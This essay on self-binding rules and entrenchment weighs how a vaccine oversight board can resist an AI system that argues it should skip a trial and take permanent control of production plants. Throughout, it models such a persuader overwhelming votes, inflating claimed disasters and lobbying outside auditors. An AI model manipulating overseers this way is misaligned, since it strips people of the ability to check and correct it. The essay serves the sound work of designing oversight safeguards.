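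Binding a future decision requires someone else who can enforce the commitment. Under American law, as Schelling described it in 1982, a person cannot check into a weight-loss camp and legally bind the managers to keep him there when he asks to leave. He also can't make a binding promise to himself, because the recipient of a promise can always release the person who made it, and here they are the same person. A board that adopts a rule, enforces it and can repeal it by an ordinary vote has made a promise to itself.

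### Binding yourself and binding other people

Elster once treated constitutions as a society's way of binding itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) explains that a comment by his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, helped change his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He observes that even Ulysses, besides binding himself, put wax in his rowers' ears. The Dickinson commentary similarly complains that Ulysses tells the men they are all in this together, but only he gets to hear the song.

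The remark applies to the vaccine board as soon as its membership changes. Members who joined last month never agreed to the trial, and those who wrote the rule may have retired. If four founding members distrusted the other three and added a six-vote requirement to keep them in check, the requirement is hardly self-restraint.

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, takes up the same difficulty for constitutions. If government rests on the consent of the governed, it is hard to see why a convention two centuries ago should pre-empt the consent of people living now. Holmes opens with Rousseau's view that it is absurd for the will to chain itself for the future. He argues in defence that constitutional rules create powers as well as limiting them, much as rules of grammar let people say things. A population with no settled way to hold elections or count votes can't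 decide anything together. A generation that inherits a working procedure can spend its time on other questions. An evidence rule helps a board in a similar way, because without one the board would have to negotiate with every applicant over how much evidence is enough.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison with Ulysses more directly. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that people who want to change a constitution have usually thought about the question and reached a different view, rather than lost control of themselves. He imagines a woman, Bridget, who settles her religious doubts in favour of faith, locks up her theological library and tells a friend never to give back the key. Later the doubts return and she asks for it. If the friend refuses, he is taking sides in her argument with herself, not rescuing her from a fit of madness. Waldron also notes that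 ropes hold by themselves, whereas judges must interpret a constitution. A people that relies on judges has therefore handed its decision to somebody else rather than tied itself to a decision of its own.

Waldron's objection should worry anyone who writes an evidence rule. Suppose a board member has studied trials for two years and concluded that sixty days would be enough. A rule written as if every change of mind were weakness would insult her and probably lead to worse decisions. Still, an evidence rule restricts her less than the constitutional rights Waldron had in mind, because it settles only what the board must know before deciding whether to give the system control. The board can also see how her case differs from the emergency request. She formed her view before anyone applied, without the applicant's help, and she would apply it to every applicant.

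### Why keep a rule when breaking it looks better?

Suppose a rule is legitimate and the board remembers why it adopted it, but breaking it looks better when the time comes to apply it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that keeping the rule would then be irrational. His 1956 article "Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism" considers someone who has worked out the consequences, fully trusts that the calculation is impartial, and knows that breaking the rule would do more good. Smart called obeying the rule anyway superstitious rule worship. He had no objection to rules of thumb, which save time and protect people from their own biases.

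A board member could quote Smart in favour of the waiver, since people will die during the trial, which is only a means of protecting people. But the board doesn't meet Smart's conditions, because it doesn't know that the waiver would do more good and can't trust the impartiality of a calculation that the applicant supplied. His charge is against overseers who keep a rule despite knowing that it does harm, so it doesn't apply to a board that keeps one because it can't tell.

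That reply may not be enough, because the member may say that she has already allowed for the system's skill and her own bias, and that the waiver still looks better to her. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a way to understand refusing even then. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes Ann, whose friend brings her a complicated investment late one evening, with an offer that expires at midnight. Ann is exhausted and doesn't trust her judgement, so she declines, though she admits that the investment may be excellent. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment, rather than a reason against the investment itself. Raz calls this an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

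If a rule gives the board an exclusionary reason, the board sets certain considerations aside instead of weighing the rule against the outbreak. The board can choose which considerations to exclude. For example, the rule might exclude the applicant's arguments for requiring less evidence but still let the board act on reports from hospitals.

A rule could lead to disaster if the board has excluded the consideration that matters. Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) offers a partial answer by distinguishing great mistakes from clear ones. Someone who adds up thirty numbers may be wrong by thousands, and nobody will see it without redoing the whole sum. But if exactly one of the numbers is a fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A board could therefore correct clear mistakes, such as a rule that requires a test from a laboratory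 that has closed, without reopening everything. An error that shows up only at the end of the system's forty-page argument may be great, but it isn't clear, and the board's judgement is least reliable in such cases.

Richard Holton, another philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion from the psychology of temptation. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he describes resolutions as intentions people form to withstand desires they expect to have later. Temptation often changes what people believe as well as what they want. A dieter who reconsiders at the dessert trolley may sincerely conclude that tonight is a sensible exception. Holton argues that strength of will consists largely in not reopening the question. A habit of not reconsidering can be rational even though reconsidering would sometimes have led to a better choice.

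Holton considers it reasonable to reconsider a resolution when circumstances differ in important ways from what one expected, or when the original reasons no longer apply. He considers it reasonable not to reconsider when one faces the very temptation the resolution was meant to resist. The vaccine board can check its minutes to see which applies here. If the members discussed outbreaks when they chose ninety days and kept the rule anyway, this outbreak is the expected temptation. If nobody mentioned outbreaks, the system has a point when it says that the board didn't have this case in mind.

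How firm a board should be depends on how often each kind of mistake happens and how much harm it does. Raz's Ann, for example, loses an excellent investment if she is tired every evening. None of these philosophers tells a board how firm to be, but economists have tried to work it out.

### What flexibility costs

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who plans how much to save. She knows that she will later have needs she can't foresee, so she has reason to keep her options open, but she also knows that she will be tempted to spend too much. When the time comes, only she can tell how much of her wish to spend is real need. If an outsider could observe and verify the need, she could solve the problem by signing a contract that released exactly the right amount.

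In the model, the later self values savings at only a fraction of what the earlier self does. Suppose that fraction is three quarters and that her need to spend can range from 0.5 to 1.5. The later self then spends as though her need were a third greater than it is. With a need of 1.2, she spends what the earlier self would have approved for a need of 1.6, which never occurs. Whenever her need is above 1.125, she spends more than any possible need could justify. The earlier self therefore loses nothing by capping her spending at the amount that suits a need of 1.5. Under certain conditions on how needs vary, the best arrangement is a minimum level of savings, with complete freedom above it.

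The interesting result for an overseer is that leeway is capped in this model, so everyone who claims a need above a certain level gets the same amount. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two of the results. They showed that the best arrangement can involve burning money, a deliberately wasteful cost, even for people whose need is greatest. Someone who has to burn money to reach her savings is less likely to withdraw them for a holiday.

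*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) models the persuader more directly. A principal, who has the authority, faces an agent who knows more about the situation but always wants to spend more than the principal would. The principal can pay for an audit that reveals the truth. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the agent choose freely up to a limit and exceed it only by requesting an audit, after which he gets exactly what the facts justify. This is an escape clause, because the rule itself specifies when someone may set it aside. Audits also stop agents with moderate needs from passing themselves off as extreme cases. But auditing everybody is never best, however cheap audits become.

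Under this theory, the vaccine board would freely approve small changes, such as starting the trial a week late, but allow large ones only after somebody independent had checked the facts. The theory assumes a perfect audit, though. If the auditors depend on the system to explain the production data to them, the audit doesn't give the board an independent check on the system's argument.

A rule can include exceptions written in advance. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, a flood rule could forbid all relief, but a rule can also prescribe different responses to different circumstances. However, nobody can list every circumstance. Lohmann's *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003) gives the example of a government that tells its central bank to keep inflation at two percent except when circumstances justify a deviation. Recessions, wars and bank runs would qualify, but the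 government might eventually treat its wish to win an election as a justification too.

Lohmann's solution is to allow the exception but penalize its use. The penalty should be low enough that using the exception is sometimes worthwhile and high enough that it isn't always. In politics, the penalty comes from audiences that punish governments for breaking their commitments. Ordinary voters can punish severely but can't easily tell a good excuse from a bad one, while specialists can tell the difference but have less power. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its targets for the money supply, explained why to the small group of experts who followed them, and kept its reputation.

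She also describes how a central banker responds when the government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. In extreme circumstances, the banker gives way just far enough to make overruling unnecessary, so the government gets some flexibility without ever incurring the penalty.

A vaccine board could require members who grant a waiver to publish their reasons under their own names and then resign. This would discourage members who know they are making an excuse. It would do much less against a superior persuader, because members who sincerely believe they are saving thousands of lives will give up their seats to do it. Their willingness to resign shows that they believe the case, but they may well believe it even if it is false.

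### When an override pays

The board can estimate how reliable its judgement must be before an override is worth having. As in the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 requests are genuine, and the board finds 90 percent of those convincing. A wrong waiver counts as nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, which is the ratio a board implicitly accepts when it insists on being 90 percent sure.

A board that never grants a waiver refuses all 300 genuine requests, which does 300 units of harm. A board that grants a waiver whenever it is convinced refuses only 30 of them, which avoids 270 units. But each unwarranted waiver does 9 units of harm, so granting 30 of those cancels the benefit. Allowing waivers is therefore better only if the board grants fewer than 30 of the 700 unwarranted requests, or about 4.3 percent.

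| Who has to convince the board | Unwarranted requests that get through | Wrong waivers | Total cost, against 300 for never waiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside test | 2% | 14 | 156 |
| Break-even | 4.3% | 30 | 300 |
| An ordinary advocate | 10% | 70 | 660 |
| A superior persuader | 80% | 560 | 5,070 |

With these numbers, a board that anyone can argue into a waiver does worse than one that never listens, even if it hears only ordinary advocates. With a superior persuader, it does about seventeen times worse. An override that depends on an outside test roughly halves the loss, so the problem is letting persuasion trigger exceptions rather than allowing exceptions at all.

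The limit may be stricter in practice, because the share of genuine requests depends on the rule. If it becomes known that the board grants waivers to convincing applicants, more applicants will skip their trials and prepare speeches instead, just as people built on the flood plain. If only one request in ten were genuine, the override would be worth having only if the board approved fewer than 1.1 percent of the unwarranted ones.

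### When refusal is itself catastrophic

The results so far depend on the number nine. An urgent plea disputes that number, because the system is telling the board that a wrong refusal would do far more harm than usual. If a wrong refusal is as bad as a wrong waiver, the override is worthwhile as long as fewer than 39 percent of unwarranted requests get through. If it is twice as bad, the limit rises to 77 percent. If it is slightly more than twice as bad, the board should do what even the superior persuader asks, although 560 of its 700 unwarranted requests succeed. An emergency therefore doesn't have to be very extreme to reverse the answer.

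Homer gives an example of such a plea from Eurylochus, one of the men who tightened the ropes. Later in book 12, the ship reaches the island where the sun god keeps his cattle. Circe has warned Ulysses that harming them would destroy his ship and crew, and he makes the men swear to leave the herds alone. The wind then keeps them on the island for a month, and the food runs out. When Ulysses goes off to pray and falls asleep, Eurylochus tells the men that starvation is the worst of all deaths. He argues that they can sacrifice the cattle now and build the god a fine temple when they get home, and that if the god sinks the ship anyway, drowning is quicker. The men agree and feast for six days. The gale drops on the seventh, and soon after they sail, Zeus sends a storm that drowns the whole crew.

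Eurylochus's argument for breaking the oath was plausible, because the men were starving and keeping it looked fatal. But he treated death by hunger as certain and the god's revenge as merely possible, when the crew had been specifically warned about the revenge and didn't know how long the wind would last. They were still catching some fish and birds, and the gale would end in a week. Only a promise restrained them, whereas they had passed the Sirens with wax in their ears and Odysseus tied to the mast.

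The vaccine board can apply the same arithmetic to the persuader's claim about urgency. Suppose a wrong refusal normally does 1 unit of harm but does 20 in a catastrophe, and a wrong waiver still does 9. Following the superior persuader would be justified only if wrong refusals did almost 19 units of harm on average. The board would therefore need to be about 93 percent sure that refusing a genuine request would cause the catastrophe.

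But if the system describes a catastrophe with a harm of 100, the board needs to be only 18 percent sure. At 1,000, the threshold falls below 2 percent. The persuader can win by describing a larger disaster, which takes no extra evidence, without making it any more likely. A board that multiplies whatever harm it hears about by some small probability can be talked into almost anything. Amador and colleagues' savings rule suggests giving no extra leeway beyond some point. The board could cap the harm that an unverified claim may count for, and go above the cap only on figures from hospitals or another country's health agency.

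The board should also count the emergency's effect on both sides of the comparison. An outbreak that makes refusal more harmful may also make a bad manufacturer more harmful, since permanent control would cover this outbreak and every later one. If both harms rise twentyfold, their ratio is still nine and the limit is still 4.3 percent.

The harm from refusing also depends on the board's other options. Suppose the catastrophe is real and independently confirmed, and refusing without doing anything else would cause 100 units of harm. The override would then be worth having even if every unwarranted request got through. But the board could instead let the system run the plants for thirty days under supervision, with engineers ready to take them back. If that prevented nine tenths of the harm, refusing permanent control would cause 10 units of harm instead of 100. The override would then be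 worth having only if fewer than 43 percent of unwarranted requests got through, and the superior persuader, at 80 percent, would again be well over that limit.

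## Evidence from people who asked to be released from their own commitments

Some people bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did with his crew, and later ask to be released. Psychiatric patients agree to treatment they expect to refuse, savers and smokers lock up their money, and gamblers ban themselves from casinos. Their experience gives a board some evidence about which commitments hold when the person who made them wants out.

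### Who signs a psychiatric directive and who enforces it

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania or severe depression and are often well in between. During an episode, they may refuse treatment they would otherwise want. While well, they can write a self-binding directive, a psychiatric Ulysses contract that instructs doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse.

The Netherlands is one of the few countries with a law for this kind of directive. It has had one since 2008, and the current rules date from January 2020. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) describe the law's requirements in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. When the person signs, someone must assess their capacity, meaning their ability to weigh their own interests in this particular matter. The directive must state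 what circumstances trigger it, what treatment the person agrees to, how long that treatment may last, how long the document stays valid and whom to contact.

The signer of a directive chooses its trigger, but other people decide whether the trigger has occurred. The care team usually notices first, and an independent psychiatrist then examines the patient. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes a procedure in which a public prosecutor petitions a civil judge. The judge must find that the person has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm, and that compulsory treatment is a proportionate last resort. Those conditions apply even when the person has signed a directive.

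Suppose a woman signs a directive in spring and refuses treatment in autumn. If she lacks capacity in autumn, the directive should normally prevail over her refusal, according to the government's explanatory memorandum to a draft reform, the *Memorie van toelichting* on Internetconsultatie.nl. If she has capacity, she can change or withdraw the directive at any time. Dutch law also protects competent objections to compulsory treatment in general, unless the person's life is in danger or they pose a serious risk to others. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in February 2022 that a judge must assess an objection when the person gives adequate reasons for it and neither exception applies, as a Gelderland court noted in Rechtspraak's *ECLI:NL:RBGEL:2022:3442* (2022).

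Judges don't always have time for that assessment. In an emergency, a Dutch mayor can order compulsory treatment for a short period, and a judge then decides whether to extend it. The Dutch Council for the Judiciary (Raad voor de rechtspraak) complains in its *Wetgevingsadvies evaluatiewet Wvggz Wzd* that these judges face short deadlines and can't appoint an expert. If they can't establish that an objecting patient lacks capacity, they have to refuse the extension. Doubt under time pressure therefore favours release, which is reasonable when the alternative is to confine someone who may be competent. A vaccine board that adopted the same default would drop its trial whenever nobody had time to check the facts.

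Ministers sent the draft reform to the Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) for advice in May 2025. It would speed up the process for people with directives. A judge would have to decide within three working days of receiving the petition, and doctors could start the treatment listed in the directive while waiting for the decision. But if the patient disputed the directive so seriously that the court needed a further expert investigation, the case would go back to the ordinary, slower procedure.

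Gloeckler and colleagues also describe the rules in Germany, where people can write binding refusals of psychiatric treatment and revoke them without any formalities. A Dutch patient, by contrast, has to meet the same conditions to revoke a directive as to sign one. Both arrangements make sense, because a German patient who revokes a refusal is only accepting care, which carries relatively little risk. A board could follow the same principle by making it easier to add a test than to remove one.

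### What people with bipolar disorder think of the idea

In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers of 932 people who reported a diagnosis. Of these, 77 percent said it was definitely or probably a good idea to have an advance plan respected even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Another 13 percent were neutral and 10 percent said no.

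The researchers also had usable written reasons from 565 people, 82 percent of whom were in favour. Of these supporters, 89 percent wrote that illness distorts their thinking, while only 13 percent mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One supporter already had such an arrangement and wrote that it "gives back the power to me". Among the 65 opponents, about half had practical worries, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the plan. Forty percent said what they think during an episode is still valid. One of them said they enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, but didn't expect to convince a psychiatrist of this.

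These figures probably overstate support among patients in general. The response rate, counting carers who filled in a parallel survey, was 5.6 percent, and the question began with the remark that some people think such a statement is a good idea. But about a third of the people who gave reasons had been detained in hospital (36 percent of supporters and 25 percent of opponents), so support doesn't seem to come mainly from people who have never faced compulsory treatment.

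A few respondents worried about pressure on the person writing the directive. One asked how anybody would know that someone hadn't befriended the signer "for financial gain". A board should take this worry more seriously than most patients need to, because a system that can persuade a board to drop its rule could also have helped to write the rule earlier, when nobody was watching for persuasion.

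### Whether the documents work in a crisis

Few Dutch patients have a self-binding directive, and doctors rarely provide compulsory treatment on the basis of one. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. The researchers believed this was the first study of people with experience of legally enforceable directives. Most interviewees said the main benefit was that patients had more control. Many also valued earlier treatment, and a psychologist recalled a patient whose recovery could take twice as long when medication came late. The policy expert said that for some people, just having the directive brought enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily.

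The interviewees also found it hard to decide when to activate a directive, and complained that the legal procedure was long and complex. The sample was small and probably skewed towards people who favoured directives, since the researchers found the patients through professionals who worked with directives. Patients who had angrily abandoned theirs would have been hard to reach that way.

Evidence on outcomes comes mostly from documents that record a patient's preferences without binding the patient to accept treatment. *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem* (Nomura and Kanou, 2026) reviews this evidence. An early trial of joint crisis plans, which patients draw up with clinicians, suggested they reduced compulsory treatment, but a larger trial didn't replicate the result. In a 2007 study, staff consulted psychiatric advance directives in only about 20 percent of crises,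 and when they did, the care matched the instructions 67 percent of the time. Nomura and Kanou argue that the trials can't show whether the plans are ineffective or services just don't use them, because nobody made sure that staff could find the plans and act on them.

England's Mental Health Act 2025 now requires health authorities to help people write such documents. Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* that patients at one London trust, which started early, had completed 77. Patients found writing them empowering but doubted that anyone would read or honour them in a crisis. The 2007 figures suggest that this doubt was reasonable. An evidence rule could fail in the same way if four board members took an emergency call at midnight and none of them had its text.

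### The later self may be competent and right

The main objection to Ulysses contracts is that the person who asks for release may be thinking clearly. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that these contracts usually apply despite the patient's resistance, when the patient is most likely legally competent. If so, the doctors would be overruling a competent adult because she once held a different opinion. She might also have learned something since signing, for example that the drug she agreed to take gives her a tremor.

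The usual reply is that a directive should apply only when someone other than the patient and the treating doctor has found that the patient lacks capacity. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self binding directives* describes researchers' recommendations for such directives, including capacity assessment and independent review. Most people in the survey by Gergel and colleagues seemed to assume the same arrangement. They described becoming ill as a distinct change, and only a dozen worried that a directive might take effect while they could still decide for themselves.

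This reply works because an assessor can examine how the patient reasons without first deciding whether she is right about the treatment. If a competent patient refuses for a bad reason, the assessor should still find her competent. The reply works less well if the assessor treats the refusal itself as a symptom, because then no refusal could count as competent. Capacity also comes and goes, and the Dutch memorandum describes an assessment as a snapshot. One survey respondent had sometimes been fully able to decide while unwell, and at other times had been unable to.

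A board can't rely on this reply. A psychiatrist could examine all seven members of the vaccine board on the evening after the system persuaded them and find no impairment. They would be rested, lucid and able to explain their reasons in detail, so the outsider would have to check what they now believe about the outbreak and the system.

### Locked savings and cigarette deposits

Economists have tested voluntary commitments in randomised trials, several of them in the Philippines. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a rural bank and 1,777 of its current and former customers. The bank offered 710 of them an account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen, and 202 accepted. After a year, average savings among everyone assigned to receive the offer, including those who had turned it down, had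 grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

Most of the savers also bought a locked money box, and only the bank had the key. A customer could easily have smashed the box, so it was more of a reminder than a barrier. The account was stricter. Customers could withdraw their money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. They had to bring a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from a local official, so the bank clerk didn't have to judge how desperate they sounded.

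Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a harsher contract in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), a trial with 2,000 smokers. They offered 781 of them an account to pay into for six months, after which the smoker took a urine test for nicotine and its by-product cotinine. Smokers got their money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11 percent signed up. Even so, people who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months, when no deposit was at stake. If the offer helped only those who signed up, more than a quarter of them quit because of it.

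A commitment can also leave people worse off. For *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered low-income Filipinos a savings account that let them choose a schedule of regular deposits and the penalty for breaking it. About 27 percent accepted. The account raised average bank savings substantially, but 55 percent of the people who opened one defaulted and paid the penalty. John's data support her explanation that they had chosen penalties too small to outweigh the temptation to break the schedule.

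A small penalty for breaking a commitment can be worse than none. Suppose that when a deposit falls due, a saver would pay up to 400 pesos to be able to spend the money instead. With no penalty, she spends it. A 500-peso penalty would lead her to make the deposit, but with a 150-peso penalty she still spends the money and loses 150 pesos as well.

John found that people who seemed to understand their own self-control problems best were less likely to sign a commitment contract, and less likely to default if they did. People with only partial insight chose weak contracts and broke them. A board that knows it can be persuaded to waive its evidence rules, but underestimates how easily, could likewise choose too weak a safeguard. For example, it might require a two-page memo for every waiver, which wouldn't be enough to stop members from granting one.

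John's savers needed a penalty because they had promised to make deposits, and no bank can force a customer to bring in cash. A lock is enough when the promise is to refrain from something, like withdrawing money early. An evidence rule is mostly a promise to refrain, since the board undertakes not to hand over control before the trial. So a board may be able to avoid guessing the right penalty if it can arrange for its vote to have no effect until an outside laboratory has filed its results.

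### Gamblers who want to come back

Self-exclusion schemes let gamblers ban themselves from casinos or betting sites. In Britain, the national online scheme GAMSTOP offers minimum terms of six months to five years and doesn't let anyone out early. Because the answer to an early request is predictable, there is little point in arguing. After the term ends, the ban stays in place until the gambler asks for its removal and waits another 24 hours.

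Researchers have studied people who break self-imposed gambling bans more than people who ask to end them. For *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010), Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people four to ten years after they had banned themselves from Missouri's casinos. Most had cut down on gambling, but half of those who tried to enter a Missouri casino after enrolling got in. The researchers therefore thought the decision to enrol had probably helped more than the guards had.

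That is encouraging for gamblers, because their own resolve helps keep them out even when exclusion is poorly enforced. Board members whom the system had persuaded would have no such resolve.

### How a persuader differs from a craving

The smoking contract suggests a good arrangement for the vaccine board. A laboratory produces a result that doesn't depend on what the smoker says, and the bank releases the money only if the result is good. The board's closest equivalent would be a trial with a pass mark set in advance, run by a body that also controls whether the transfer can go ahead. A stated number of confirmed cases from named hospitals would be a better trigger for an exception than "an outbreak has begun", since people can argue about what counts as an outbreak.

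In all these cases, the temptation to break the commitment comes from within the person who signed it and doesn't affect the third party who controls it. The Dutch judge isn't manic, and the bank clerk doesn't crave the customer's cigarettes. The vaccine system, however, could take its case to the outside body after failing to persuade the board, and might find one tired official easier to convince than seven board members. Giving control to a third party therefore helps only if the system can't easily reach that party or the party has no discretion to use.

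People also know roughly how strong their cravings are, so John's savers could in principle have learned from a few missed deposits how large a penalty they needed. But the vaccine system can always describe a worse disaster, so a penalty that was high enough last year may be too low today. This is another reason to prefer a lock to a fine.

People with bipolar disorder often write their directives after several episodes, so they can describe from experience what they are like when ill. One survey respondent supported self-binding "provided the circumstances have been foreseen". A board preparing for its only irreversible decision has no earlier episode to learn from. As a rough substitute, the system, or another like it, could argue for waivers in practice cases with known right answers, and the board could count how often its members agree.

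Personal commitments and a board's evidence rules also differ in whom they harm when enforced. A smoker who fails the test loses her own deposit, and a patient who regrets her directive at least wrote it herself. The people who fall ill while the vaccine board waits for its trial never agreed to its rule, so the board owes them a better reason for refusing to waive it than its own earlier promise.

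## Writing the clause on how the rule may be changed

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. The vaccine board would entrench its trial by requiring six of its seven votes to alter it. Constitution-writers have also used waiting periods, elections, vetoes for outsiders, punishments for anyone who proposes a change, and provisions that nobody may amend at all. Most of these devices target formal amendment. If that route is blocked, a persuader can still ask for a one-off exemption, a deferral of the evidence, a lenient interpretation of the rule, or a series of small cuts to it, so the board has to check each device against all five routes.

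### Punishing the proposer

In 431 BC, the first year of its war with Sparta, Athens set aside a thousand talents, roughly 26 tonnes of silver. According to Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Richard Crawley's translation, in a 1914 edition), the Athenians reserved the money for defending the city against an attack by sea and made it a capital offence to propose any other use or to put such a proposal to the vote.

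The reserve stayed untouched for nineteen years, even after Athens lost a huge expedition in Sicily in 413 BC. The following year Chios, its greatest remaining ally, revolted. Thucydides writes that "in the consternation of the moment" the Athenians lifted the death penalty on proposers and then voted to spend the money on manning ships. The penalty covered motions about the money, but it evidently didn't deter anyone from moving to lift it.

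This wasn't obviously a mistake. A revolt across the Aegean was close to the naval emergency the Athenians had saved for, and they fought on for another eight years. The penalty had also kept people from raiding the reserve for lesser purposes. But it didn't help the assembly tell a real emergency from an invented one, so a false report could have frightened them into opening the reserve just as quickly.

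Another Athenian decree, probably from 434/3 BC, included the two steps in the rule. In the translation by Attic Inscriptions Online, *Decrees relating to the treasury of the Other Gods*, it restricted spending from Athena's treasure to certain building works. Anyone who wanted to use the money for something else first needed the people to vote him immunity, and faced penalties if he made his proposal without it. A board could copy this by voting first on whether to consider a waiver. But the surviving text doesn't require an interval between the two votes, and a system that can persuade the board to grant a waiver can probably persuade it to consider one the same morning. The extra vote would be a stronger safeguard if it depended on something the members could check, such as hospital records.

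The harshest recorded penalty for proposing a change to the law may be a legend. Demosthenes described it in *Against Timocrates* (J. H. Vince's translation, 1935), a speech he wrote for a prosecutor named Diodorus. He claimed that among the Locrians, a Greek people, anyone proposing a new law had to wear a noose around his neck, which was pulled tight if the assembly rejected the law. He said they had reportedly passed only one new law in more than two hundred years. Under their old law, a man who destroyed another's eye lost one of his own. A one-eyed man whose enemy was threatening to knock out his remaining eye proposed that anyone who blinded a one-eyed man should lose both eyes, and the Locrians agreed.

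Demosthenes was helping Diodorus prosecute Timocrates for proposing a bad law, so he had good reason to improve the story. Even in his version, though, the noose doesn't filter out bad proposals. The one-eyed man risked his life because he thought it wouldn't be worth living if he lost his other eye. His proposal fixed a real flaw in the old law, but someone equally desperate could have proposed a terrible amendment. We also can't know how many useful corrections people with less at stake kept to themselves.

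A penalty on proposers discourages casual requests for exemptions, deferrals and amendments, including the small ones that add up. It has no effect on a generous reading of the existing rule, because nobody has to propose a change. It also puts the risk on the wrong party. The vaccine system can't put forward a motion itself, so a member it has convinced would do so in good faith.

The case against Timocrates suggests a milder restriction. His law would have helped three men whom a court had ordered to repay public money, and the prosecutor asked why Athens should write a new law for them when others had submitted to the old ones. The vaccine board could provide that no amendment applies to applications it has already received. The system could still argue that ten days of testing are enough, but only later applicants would benefit. This blocks amendments tailored to the current case while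 letting the board improve its rule. It wouldn't block an exemption, which is tailored to the current case by definition, so the board needs a separate limit on those.

### Requiring more votes

A supermajority requirement protects a board against a persuader who wins over only a bare majority. How much it helps depends on how often the persuader wins over each member and whether the members err independently.

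Suppose the superior persuader from the earlier examples tries to persuade the seven members one at a time. It convinces each of them 90 percent of the time when an exception is warranted and 80 percent of the time when one isn't, and no member's verdict affects another's. As before, 30 percent of requests are warranted.

| Votes required | Chance of passing if warranted | Chance of passing if not | Chance that a request that passes is warranted |
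|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 96.7% | 30.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 85.2% | 32.9% |
| 6 of 7 | 85.0% | 57.7% | 38.7% |
| 7 of 7 | 47.8% | 21.0% | 49.4% |

Against a superior persuader, even a board that must vote unanimously is slightly more likely to be wrong than right when it grants a request, and it also refuses more than half of warranted requests. An ordinary advocate convinces each member of a bad case only 10 percent of the time, so a simple majority would stop all but about three in a thousand unwarranted requests, and requiring more votes would add little.

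The benefit is probably even smaller in practice, because the members hear the same arguments together. If all seven members are always fooled by the same arguments, 80 percent of the unwarranted requests pass whether the board requires four votes or seven. A board would gain more by having two members judge from different evidence than by raising the threshold from five to six.

The clause's wording matters as much as the number of votes it requires. If it requires six votes to "amend" the trial but doesn't cover waivers, four members can grant an exemption, so the supermajority only makes exemptions more attractive than amendments. The clause should name exemptions and deferrals as well. This would also slow down a persuader who works in small steps, since each cut would need six votes. Four members could still read the rule generously if they can decide what counts as a trial.

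### Delay, an election and outside consent

The Athenians lifted their penalty and opened their reserve while they were still in shock over Chios. A compulsory delay between the two votes would have given them time to calm down. If a system can argue just as well a month later, a delay helps mainly by giving other people time to check its claims. An epidemiologist in another country can rerun the forecast, or a journalist can ring the hospitals. If the board keeps the proposal confidential for the whole month, it loses most of that benefit.

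Sweden combines delay with a change of decision-makers. Its parliament must pass a change to the fundamental laws twice in the same words, with a general election in between. The proposal must normally be introduced at least nine months before the election, but five sixths of the parliament's constitutional committee can agree to shorten that period. The drafters made this waiver harder to get than the amendment itself.

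The vaccine board could hold its second vote after some members' terms had ended. The new members wouldn't have sat through months of the system's briefings or tied their reputations to the first vote. The wait would make it hard to pass an amendment during a single outbreak and would interrupt a series of small cuts to the rule. But a patient system could start briefing the new members on their first day, and whoever appoints them could choose people who already favour the change. The board would also have to wait just as long to correct an honest mistake, such as a rule naming a laboratory that has closed.

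Outside consent means the board can't change its rule unless somebody else agrees. For example, three quarters of the American states have to ratify an amendment to the US constitution. For the vaccine board, the outsider might be the national parliament or a foreign medicines agency. This protects the rule even if the system has completely won over the board, which no number of the board's own votes can do. It covers exemptions and deferrals if the clause mentions them, and an outsider who sees the whole series of small changes may notice what they are leading to. However, it gives little protection if the board alone decides whether it is changing the rule or merely applying it.

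Outsiders can also press for weaker rules. Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of his book on self-amendment, mentions that New Mexico changed its amendment clause under pressure from the federal government. Congress thought the original procedure was too rigid, and may have been right. It made statehood conditional on the territory's voters deciding whether to adopt an easier procedure, and they adopted it in 1911. But an outsider whose approval or money a board needs could likewise ask for a looser rule in return.

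### Amending the amendment clause first

Athens had a broader safeguard that combined several of these devices. Any citizen could challenge a proposal in court for breaking existing law. According to a note in Charles Forster Smith's translation of Thucydides, the accuser's oath to prosecute suspended a decree that the assembly had already passed, and it kept a draft from going to the assembly until the court had ruled. A proposer who lost faced a fine or death.

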